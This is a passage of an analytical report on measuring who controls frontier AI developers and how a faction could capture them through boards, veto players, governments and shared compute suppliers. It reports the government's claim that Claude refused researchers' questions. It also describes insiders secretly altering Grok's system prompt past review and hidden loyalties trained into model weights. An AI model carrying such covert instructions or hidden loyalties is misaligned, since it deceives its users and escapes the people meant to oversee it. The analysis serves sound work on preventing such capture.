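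Under the strict definition, a trust that others can overrule is not an independent controller. The founders cannot overrule it alone, though, and persuading enough employees would be slow and hard to hide. A measurer could list the trust as the ultimate controller and record the override as a second route to control.

thezvi thinks the trust will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. At that stage, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. An outsider who won every election would need at least two annual votes to replace most of the directors.

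### Four people and half the compute

The table combines these results with the compute shares for December 2025.

| Developer | Who has the final say | People a faction needs | Share of the five developers' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | A majority of its directors | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 2 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 3 of 5 trustees, if a simple majority decides | 19.4% |
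| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | 1 | 10.0% |

Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk therefore control the developers that use about 52 per cent of this compute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still the smallest group of developers that uses a majority of it, but the four founders are the smallest group of people who control a majority, because controlling OpenAI would require most of its board.

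The 52 per cent majority is uncertain because the founders' three developers have only about 260,000 H100e more than the other two. In the same rough bell-curve check as before, the founders' three have a majority about 65 per cent of the time.

This measure of control also leaves out the power to withhold computing capacity that a firm depends on. Semafor reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use its Colossus data centre in Tennessee. The deal gives Musk some power to interrupt Anthropic's models, but not to direct them.

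A faction that needs only one developer would have to capture only one person, because Meta and SpaceX each have a single controller who is also the chief executive. No other shareholder has the votes to remove either man. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a faction might capture the chief executive but not the board, and it would then have only until the directors found out and acted. It is therefore worth recording, for each developer, both how many people can order a misuse of its AI and how many it takes to stop them.

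### Approval inside the firm

An engineer with the right access can change a model without owning any shares in the company. The simplest change is to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's message. Someone with access could also remove safeguards for a favoured customer, copy the weights, or alter the training so that the model behaves differently from then on.

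xAI's chatbot, Grok, showed twice in 2025 how few people this can take. In February users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

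One person was able to make the May change, although the rules required at least two. The measurer should therefore check whether the software enforces a second approval or a policy merely requires one.

Requiring a second approval can make it much less likely that a faction is able to change the instructions. Suppose 40 engineers can each change them alone, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working for the faction. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33 per cent. If two of the 40 must agree, the faction needs two of them, and its chance falls to about 6 per cent. If the second approval must come from a separate security team of five, each with the same 1 per cent chance, the faction's chance falls to about 1.6 per cent.

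These figures assume that nobody can order the approvers to agree, but a chief executive who can dismiss all 45 people may be able to. Anthropic introduced a two-person rule in May 2025 for access to its model weights, mainly to prevent theft.

An approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss would be different. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Foundation has a safety committee that can hold back a release, but executives may never need a release decision for a system they use privately.

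For each kind of change, the measurer needs to know who can make it, who must approve it, who can dismiss the approvers, and who would notice afterwards. The last question matters most for training, because a hidden loyalty in the weights might escape even the people who approved the training run, whereas anyone with access to a system prompt can read it. Companies publish little about these procedures, so outsiders may have to rely on auditors or former staff.

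### When OpenAI's board had the votes

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tested how much power formal control gave it in practice. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and investors could not vote on the board's members. Tracing control of OpenAI would have led to six directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

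On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used their majority on the six-member board to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and to remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, himself a director, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company surviving. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained on the board.

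The trace would have correctly identified who could dismiss Altman, but it would have missed the people who could pressure the board into reversing the decision. Microsoft and the staff had no votes, and no voting-power index includes the leverage they did have. They could withhold money, computers and labour, and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant employees could leave together.

This was a single case, and in some ways unusual. The board gave almost no explanation, which made it easier for staff to unite against it. Zuckerberg or Musk would be in a stronger position in a similar fight because each both controls his company and runs it as chief executive, although either could still lose much of his staff.

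One correction is to ask whose cooperation each controller needs to carry out a decision, and whether those people could refuse together. At OpenAI in 2023, those people were several hundred researchers and engineers. Their number should fall as AI takes over more of the research, so a board that dismissed a chief executive would have fewer resignations to fear. But if AI systems did the chief executive's work and nobody else could lock him out of them, he might not need to leave. The measurer should therefore record who controls administrator access to the models, as well as who has the votes.

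## Counting vetoes in government

A president who wants to misuse AI may not need to persuade anyone on a company's board, because the government can buy the system. Officials, legislators, judges and suppliers could still obstruct the president. Political scientists have a well-developed method for counting such people, though they built it to study legislation.

### Which changes everyone would accept

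*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A new law in Greece needs only the parliament's agreement. In the United States it needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to overrule the president.

Tsebelis assumes that each veto player has a favourite policy and prefers policies closer to it. A change can happen only if every veto player prefers the new policy to the present one. He calls the set of policies that meet this condition the *winset*.

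Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how freely agencies may use AI to watch people inside the country, and current law stands at 30. The House prefers 50, the Senate 60 and the president 90. The House would accept anything between 30 and 70, since those points are closer to 50 than current law is. The Senate would accept anything between 30 and 90, and the president anything above 30. All three would accept only a change to a point between 30 and 70.

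Removing the Senate's veto would not change that range, because the Senate accepts everything that the House and the president both accept. This is called *absorption*. On a line, it happens to any player whose favourite point lies between those of two others. A constitutional court with a favourite point of 20 would not be absorbed. It would reject every move above 30, so the law could not change.

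An absorbed player can become the one that limits change if a faction captures another player. If a faction bribed enough members to move the House's favourite point to 95, the House would accept anything above 30, and the Senate would then set the limit, at 90. Analysts should therefore keep absorbed players on a reserve list and recalculate after each hypothetical capture. They can leave out a player who takes orders from another, since capturing the player who gives the orders captures both.

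Whoever makes the proposal also has an advantage. If the House drafts a bill that the others can only accept or reject, it can get its preferred outcome of 50, whereas the president can get 70 if he makes the offer. Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems Congress usually makes the offer on legislation. With AI contracts the executive makes it, because the executive signs first and everyone else has to react.

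### Two ways to score a country

The World Bank's Database of Political Institutions, which the economist Thorsten Beck and colleagues introduced in 2001, includes a count called CHECKS. It starts at one for the chief executive and adds one if that person won a competitive election. In a presidential system, it adds one for each chamber of the legislature, unless the president's party has a majority in the lower house and its leaders decide which candidates get seats. In a parliamentary system, it adds one for each party the government needs for its majority. It also adjusts for parties that are allied with the government but closer to the opposition on economic policy. The United States scores at least four, and a country without competitive elections scores one.

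One of the United States' four points is for the election itself. Elections restrain presidents, but they do not add a person who can refuse an order, so anyone measuring the risk of capture should subtract that point.

The management scholar Witold Henisz designed his index of political constraints for investors who worry that a government will change its policies after they have built a power station. The index is based on simple geometry and runs from 0, when the executive can do anything, towards 1.

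If the favourite points of *n* players fall at random on a line of length 1, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps, each 1/(*n* + 1) long on average. The two outermost players have *n* − 1 of these gaps between them, so the players span (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the line on average, which is 1/3 for two players and 1/2 for three. If the status quo also falls at random, this average span equals the chance that it lands between the outermost players, where any move would make at least one of them worse off.

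The scores in Henisz's *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (2015) are higher, at 2/3 for two players and 4/5 for three, because he also counts a partial constraint when the players agree to a change but only within limits. With two players, he places their favourite points and the status quo at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, in any of six orders. In two of these orders the status quo is in the middle, so the players can't agree on any change and the constraint is 1. In the other four, the status quo is at one end of the three points. If it is at 1/4, for example, both players accept anything from 1/4 to 3/4, which is half the line, so the constraint is 1/2. The average over the six orders is 2/3.

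With three players, the status quo lies between the outermost two half the time, and the constraint is then 1. The other half of the time, the players agree on 2/5 of the line, so the constraint is 3/5. The average constraint is therefore 4/5.

| Players | Chance that no change is possible | Henisz's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

The third veto player adds much less to the score than the second. That makes sense for an investor but is misleading for measuring the risk of capture. If a faction has to capture every veto player and has an independent 5 per cent chance with each, a third player makes its success twenty times less likely.

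Henisz then corrects for party loyalty. He calculates *f*, the chance that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. For a large chamber, *f* is almost exactly 1 − HHI/10,000, where the HHI is calculated from the parties' shares of seats. With one chamber, the score is 2/3 × *f* if the executive's party controls it and 2/3 × (1 − *f*) if the opposition does. With two chambers, he averages the two results and uses 4/5 in place of 2/3. For example, if *f* is 1/4 in a single chamber, the score is 1/6 when the president's party dominates it and 1/2 when the opposition does. Where the legislature has no effective power, the score is 0.

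These corrections work badly for a closely divided two-party legislature like the US Congress. When each party has about half the seats, *f* is about 1/2, and so is 1 − *f*. The score is therefore about 0.40 whether the president's party controls both chambers, one or neither.

Neither index covers everyone who might block a decision. Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, used an earlier version of his index that allowed for five possible veto points, including the courts and the states or provinces. He found that countries with more constraints grew faster. The later version leaves out courts and states because the data were too poor, and Henisz says it also omits the political role of the army. Both indices give a country one score for all decisions, although a president who needs consent from three others to pass a law may need none to sign a contract.

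### Counting for one action

A better approach for AI is to count the vetoes over a single action:

1. Name the action and the person who would start it. "Misusing AI" is too vague. "The president orders the Defense Department to run a language model over records about people inside the country" is specific enough.
2. List everyone whose consent the law requires, and everyone whose cooperation the action needs in practice, such as the supplier of the model.
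3. Strike out anyone the initiator can dismiss or replace in time.
4. Strike out anyone the initiator can bypass, by using a different supplier, budget or legal power.
5. Treat people who take orders from the same person or party as one.
6. Count who remains. List separately those who could only reverse the action later, and how long they would take.

Tsebelis gives an example of the fourth step. When President Mitterrand of France, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign some of the government's ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Counting Mitterrand as a veto player over the policy would have been wrong, because he could block only one way of enacting it.

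### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. They later disagreed about how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a request from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop the limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

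On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. This allowed the department to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, in addition to ending its own use. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the use of one of the laws was invalid and that the department had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the ruling still left the department free to switch to another supplier.

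On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The judges also found that he had skipped a procedure the law required, but called this a harmless error.

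The government argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This kind of review is a much weaker check than having judges decide the question afresh.

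On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the designation remained in force.

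Anthropic therefore had a veto over the terms on which the department could use Claude. It used that veto, and claims to have lost billions of dollars in business as a result. It had no veto over surveillance or autonomous weapons themselves, because the department could use another supplier.

The next supplier might also refuse. OpenAI's contracts with the department forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits help only if someone can detect a breach and then cut off the model. The parties could also disagree about how much surveillance counts as "mass".

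Suppliers can block the action only if every capable one refuses. If each of the five American developers had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent, so the department would find a willing supplier about two times out of three. Excluding a company that refuses also leaves a more compliant group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the ruling opens the way to harsher treatment of contractors the government dislikes. If fear of such treatment lowered each remaining developer's chance of refusing to 50 per cent, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6 per cent.

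A company's ability to refuse is not always a protection, though. If the faction were a developer's own leaders, they could use that ability to withhold AI from an army trying to stop them. The Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier is reasonable in that case, and the measurer should count vetoes separately for it.

### The American count

The table applies the procedure to the surveillance order, with the president as the initiator. Lawyers would dispute some of the entries.

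| Who could refuse | How the president could get round them | Counts as a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary and senior officials | Dismiss them | No |
| Congress | Use money it has already approved | No |
| Any single developer | Use another developer or an open-weight model | No |
| All capable developers together | None, if no open-weight model is good enough | Yes, if all refuse |
| The court that approves foreign-intelligence wiretaps | Use records that agencies already hold or can buy | Only if the plan needs wiretaps |
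| Other federal courts | None, but they usually act afterwards | Listed separately |

If the agencies already have the records and one supplier is willing, the president needs no one else's consent, so the veto count is zero. It rises to one if the plan requires wiretaps, and to two if every capable supplier also refuses. The Defense Department has rules about collecting information on Americans, but they rest on an executive order, which a president can change.

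If the president instead wanted a new law permitting the surveillance, he would need both the House and the Senate to pass it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so he would usually need some opposition votes too. The same president can therefore face two vetoes over a law and none over a purchase.

Congress would find it much harder to intervene after the government has bought a model. It could ban the model's use, but the president could veto the ban, and 34 senators or 146 representatives would be enough to sustain the veto. Congress also needs to know what the government is doing. President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

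Federal judges are harder to bypass because the president cannot dismiss them, but they take time to rule. Judge Lin ruled 177 days after Hegseth's designation. Judges can issue temporary orders much sooner, but a faction that needed only three months could finish before a final ruling like hers.

The count also depends on who starts the action. If the defence secretary acted alone, the president would be a veto player, because he can stop the secretary and the secretary cannot dismiss him.

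### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Cybernews reports in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

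None of the four agencies here adds a veto over the president, though a list of agencies would include them all. He can dismiss Clayton, Michael and Kupor. Congress meant the FTC to be more independent and allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for specific reasons, but Trump removed two commissioners in March 2025 anyway. A president can also choose a different commissioner as chair.

The four leaders might restrain each other. Michael cannot dismiss Clayton, so Clayton could object to something Michael had started, but the objection would last only while the president supported it. The force must first write a report within 120 days, including recommendations on how the government could respond to AI incidents under its existing powers. If the force later gained the power to approve or block models, the measurer would need to add it to the veto count for actions that begin inside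 an agency or a company. A faction could then also use the force to reach several developers at once, a form of dependence that needs a separate correction.

A supplier can also have a role in government. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, is one of three co-leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory project on future military technology that Michael oversees. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy and that a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. The Pentagon cannot dismiss Musk from his own company, so he still counts as independent. But his advisory role makes it less safe to assume that he would refuse a Pentagon request.

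### Many developers under one party

China has several developers of capable models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu. A measure based only on the number of firms or their market shares could make control look less concentrated there than in the United States.

The Chinese Communist Party controls the government, the courts and the army, and can overrule all of them. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. A founder who cannot complete a share sale against the government's wishes probably could not refuse to give it an AI model.

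Under Tsebelis's rules, a disciplined party that controls every institution counts as one veto player, because institutions with the same preferences don't add separate vetoes. China's legislature is a clear example. In March 2018 it removed the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. A second chamber elected in the same way would not add a veto player.

For the surveillance order, then, five or more developers count as a single decision-maker. It is less clear how many people a faction would need to control that decision-maker. The party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members. A faction would need four of them if they really decide by majority vote, but only Xi Jinping if the others all defer to him. Outsiders cannot observe the meetings, so a careful analyst would report a range of one to four.

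In the United States, this action can also depend on one person's decision, as the table shows. The difference is mostly in what can happen next. Anthropic was able to refuse in public, sue the government, win one of its two cases and sell shares on the stock market while the other was still in court. An American president who gives such an order also faces judges he did not choose and a Congress that may change hands. They cannot always prevent the initial action, but they make it harder to sustain for years.

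### How a count can mislead

*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) reviews the research on veto players and finds three recurring problems: deciding who the players are, finding out what they want, and deciding whether one veto is equivalent to another.

Listing the veto players before looking at what happened makes it harder to choose them to fit the result. In one study Ganghof discusses, a powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, though it seemed to face no veto player. The researcher explained this by splitting the government into several players. Someone studying AI could do the same by learning that a project had stalled and then deciding that a particular Pentagon office must have had a veto.

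Preferences are difficult to observe because researchers usually infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence wiretaps rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. We can't tell from the approval rate alone how much of a veto the court has, because the judges may approve almost anything or officials may not submit applications they expect to lose. In 2013 the court's presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially after the judges reviewed them.

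Henisz makes a related point about formal vetoes. A constitutional power to refuse doesn't show that anyone would use it today, even if it has been used before. The best evidence is a refusal that left the refuser worse off, as Anthropic's did. Without such evidence, the measurer can report both how many actors hold the formal power and how many have recently used it against the same initiator.

Vetoes also differ in how many people a faction would have to win over. The House of Representatives and the president each count as one player, but controlling a full House takes 218 votes. The appeals court's decision against Anthropic needed two judges. Any report of the count should therefore include the smallest number of people who could give each player's consent.

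Ganghof warns that researchers have produced so many indices, covering anywhere from two to ten kinds of veto player, that at least one is likely to match whatever they want to explain. The indices also rank countries quite differently. A government that wanted to look well protected could pick a favorable one, so it is better to choose the action and the counting rules before counting vetoes, and to keep both the same from year to year.

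### When a faction breaks the rules

Counting vetoes applies only to changes made within the rules, and a coup breaks those rules. If soldiers have already occupied the Senate, its votes do not stop them. The outcome then depends on who will obey the faction behind the coup and whether rival armed forces will resist.

Veto counts are more useful for executive coups, which often begin with legal steps. Suppose the constitutional court in the earlier example, whose favourite point is 20, blocks every increase in surveillance. The president then fills its vacancies with loyalists until its favourite point is 80. The court keeps the same powers on paper, but the House and the president now absorb it, and the law can move from 30 to as far as 70. A simple count would stay at two, because the effective vetoes are the court and the president before the appointments, and the House and the president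 afterwards. The measurer should therefore also work out each year which changes all the players would accept. If that range suddenly widens, it could reveal the danger before anyone has openly broken the law.

Adding vetoes also has risks. Tsebelis argues that a presidential system with too many may be unable to respond to a crisis, and that the regime may fall as a result. A faction could then present its takeover as the only way to get anything done. It would be safer to require several consents only for a few dangerous actions, such as using a model against the country's own population, and to let the government act quickly on everything else.

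## Correcting for dependence between actors

A faction could capture five developers at once if it can reach them all through something they share. They may rent machines from the same company, take money from the same investor or answer to the same government. A *common channel* is any supplier, law, official, investor or software component through which a faction could capture several actors together. Five developers that share a common channel can amount to fewer than five independent actors.

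### What one shared weakness does to the risk

Suppose the five developers from the earlier calculations each have a 5 per cent chance of being captured separately, and there is also a 2 per cent chance that the faction captures all of them through a common channel. The faction captures none only if the common channel fails and every separate attempt fails too. Its chance of capturing at least one is therefore 1 − 0.98 × 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 24.2 per cent. Its chance of capturing all five is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or almost exactly 2 per cent.

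| What the faction needs | No common channel | Channel reaches all five | Channel reaches three of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 22.6% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Three or more | 0.12% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 0.005% |

The shared channel barely changes the risk if one developer is enough, but multiplies it by 64,000 if all five are needed. Adding developers who share the channel cannot bring that second risk below 2 per cent. With two developers who have nothing in common, it would be 0.25 per cent.

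If the faction needs a majority of the five actors, a cloud company that serves three of them is as dangerous as one that serves all five, but a faction that needs all five still has to capture the other two separately.

These figures add the 2 per cent risk to each developer's 5 per cent. If the 5 per cent already included it, each developer's separate risk would be only about 3.1 per cent. The chance of capturing at least one would fall to 16.1 per cent, because captures would tend to happen together. The chance of capturing all five would still be 2 per cent.

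The 2 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure for a real channel. But when the faction needs everyone, the result is nearly the same as the channel's own risk, so estimating that risk carefully is more useful than refining the 5 per cent.

### What each channel allows

Depending on the channel, a faction may be able to *cut off* a developer, *inspect* its models and data, *seize* its machines or *direct* its models. The table shows what is plausible for each channel, though contracts, courts and encryption can all limit what a faction can do.

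| Who holds the channel | Cut off | Inspect | Seize | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company renting out compute | Yes | If it can read what its machines hold | Yes | Only by tampering |
| Investor | Future money | If its contract gives it information | Rarely | Only with enough votes |
| Chip supplier | New chips | No | No | No |
| Government | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its territory | If the developer obeys |
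| Parties to a joint agreement | No | Through a shared auditor | No | Only if its standards are binding |
| Developer of a model that many agencies use | Yes, if it runs the model | Whatever agencies send to it | No | Yes, in every agency |

Investments connect many of the companies on the American list. In the dataset that Cen and colleagues built from public documents, Microsoft appears as an investor in OpenAI in 48 months, and investment links Google and Anthropic in 40. Nvidia invested in xAI in January 2026. A month later, one news report said it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another put the figure at about $20 billion. Nvidia can therefore have money in two rivals that also need its chips, which gives it influence over both, but it cannot direct either without votes or board seats. Lenders can matter too. Epoch AI notes that some owners pledge their data centres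 as security for loans, so a lender might be able to take the chips if the owner stopped paying.

Nvidia's main power is its control over the supply of new chips. It made most of the AI compute owned by Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google is less exposed, because its own chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. If Nvidia refused to sell a developer new chips, the effect would be gradual, because the installed ones would keep running. Suppose two developers had equal compute, and one received no more chips while the other quadrupled its compute each year. The first would have about 70 per cent as much compute as the second after three months, and a quarter as much after a year.

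The federal government has jurisdiction over all five developers because their parent companies are American. In June 2026, the president ordered the creation of a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The system gives officials some power to inspect models but none to direct them.

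Developers can also resist, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon pressed it to drop its limits on military use. If a faction has a 2 per cent chance of capturing the government and each developer then has an even chance of giving in, the risk that the faction captures all five is about 0.08 per cent. This is much lower than 2 per cent but around 2,500 times the risk with no common channel.

### The White House accord

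On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six were Nvidia and the companies behind the five developers, so the agreement connects everyone on the core list.

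The one-page accord has four layers, as Crowell & Moring explain. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess both, and an independent committee of the board should receive the results.

The accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to give orders to a developer, so a faction could more plausibly act through the auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. If all five developers nevertheless hired the same firm, a faction that corrupted it could learn about the weaknesses of all five and hide signs that one had been captured. If each hired a different firm, the faction would have to corrupt all five firms to hide problems everywhere, but it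 would have five chances to corrupt at least one and learn about that developer's weaknesses.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could help them warn each other about a faction, but could also lead all five to adopt the same monitoring software, and a flaw in it would affect them all. The meetings also carry legal risks, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. For now, the accord belongs on the graph of dependencies as a weak link. It would become a stronger one if Congress made its standards binding or gave one official the power to enforce them.

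### Drawing the links between suppliers and developers

To correct a count for dependence, the measurer draws a point for each actor and an arrow from each supplier to every actor that relies on it. The measurer labels each arrow with which of the four powers it carries, what share of the recipient's supply it represents and how quickly the supplier could use that power. The measurer then keeps only the arrows carrying a power that the faction needs and the supplier could use in time, and finds the smallest group of suppliers that satisfies the capture rule.

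Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 25 per cent and Meta about 10, which leaves roughly 36 per cent for the other three. It would therefore take three owners to control a majority, or four if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have nearly equal shares.

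These are world figures, and a faction in one country could not seize all of that hardware. It is more useful to look at who supplies each of the five developers. The table combines Epoch's account of the rental deals, Google's contract with SpaceX, and Microsoft's supply to Anthropic, which an analyst mentions in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

| Supplier of compute | Developers it supplied by late 2026 |
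|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Google |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Oracle | OpenAI, Meta |
| Meta | Meta |

Google and SpaceX together supply all five developers. But some of these links are small, and a developer can survive losing a minor supplier. OpenAI's main suppliers, for example, are still Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it has only recently added Google and Amazon.

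A stricter test is to find the fewest suppliers that could together take away more than half of the five developers' combined compute. At the end of 2025, Google, Amazon and Meta could have done so. Google and Meta owned most of the compute their own laboratories used, and Amazon and Google together supplied nearly all of Anthropic's. Google, Meta and Anthropic had 61.5 per cent of the total. Google and Microsoft might have been enough, but only if Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's compute, and Epoch does not publish that share. The minimum capture set over suppliers therefore contains two or three companies.

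A faction that wanted to take away more than half of *each* developer's compute would have needed between four and seven suppliers. It would have needed Google, Meta and SpaceX, because each supplied its own laboratory. It would have needed between one and three more for OpenAI. It would also have needed Amazon for Anthropic, unless Google supplied more than half of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100e for Anthropic, or 42 per cent of Anthropic's total, so Google could have supplied at most 58 per cent.

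Counting suppliers can therefore give a larger or smaller number than counting developers. These sets show who could cut the developers off, but not who could direct their models.

The power to direct a developer's models and the power to withdraw its rivals' compute are most dangerous when one actor holds both. Someone who controlled Google could direct Google DeepMind's models and withdraw some of the compute used by three competitors. Someone who controlled SpaceX could direct SpaceXAI's models and withdraw some of the compute used by Anthropic and Google. If the capture rule requires directing one developer and weakening the others, the measurer should give these two companies special attention, even though neither can command its rivals.

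### How fast SpaceX could cut off Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX show why each arrow needs a time limit. In May 2026, Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for a short lease. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging", but added that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

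*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX reported that either company could leave the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, the companies had amended the deal. The price would rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company could give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. With the 90 days' notice, SpaceX could lawfully withdraw no earlier than the start of April 2027.

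Google's contract with SpaceX also has a 90-day notice period, which Google can use from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

Ninety days is enough time to rent machines elsewhere if anyone has them to spare, but much less than the nine months or more needed to build a new site. The contract also restrains only a supplier that expects to obey it. A faction in control of SpaceX could switch off the machines immediately and face a lawsuit later, especially if it expected to control the courts as well.

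Anthropic would struggle to replace so much capacity. It spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or $1.5 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. From December, it should be paying SpaceX alone twice that monthly amount. Anthropic says demand for its models consistently exceeds its compute. SpaceX, by contrast, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers because frontier compute is so scarce.

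SpaceX would also lose revenue if the contract ended. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That is a good reason for an ordinary company to keep the contract, but it would matter less to a faction that cared more about power than revenue.

### When several suppliers restore independence

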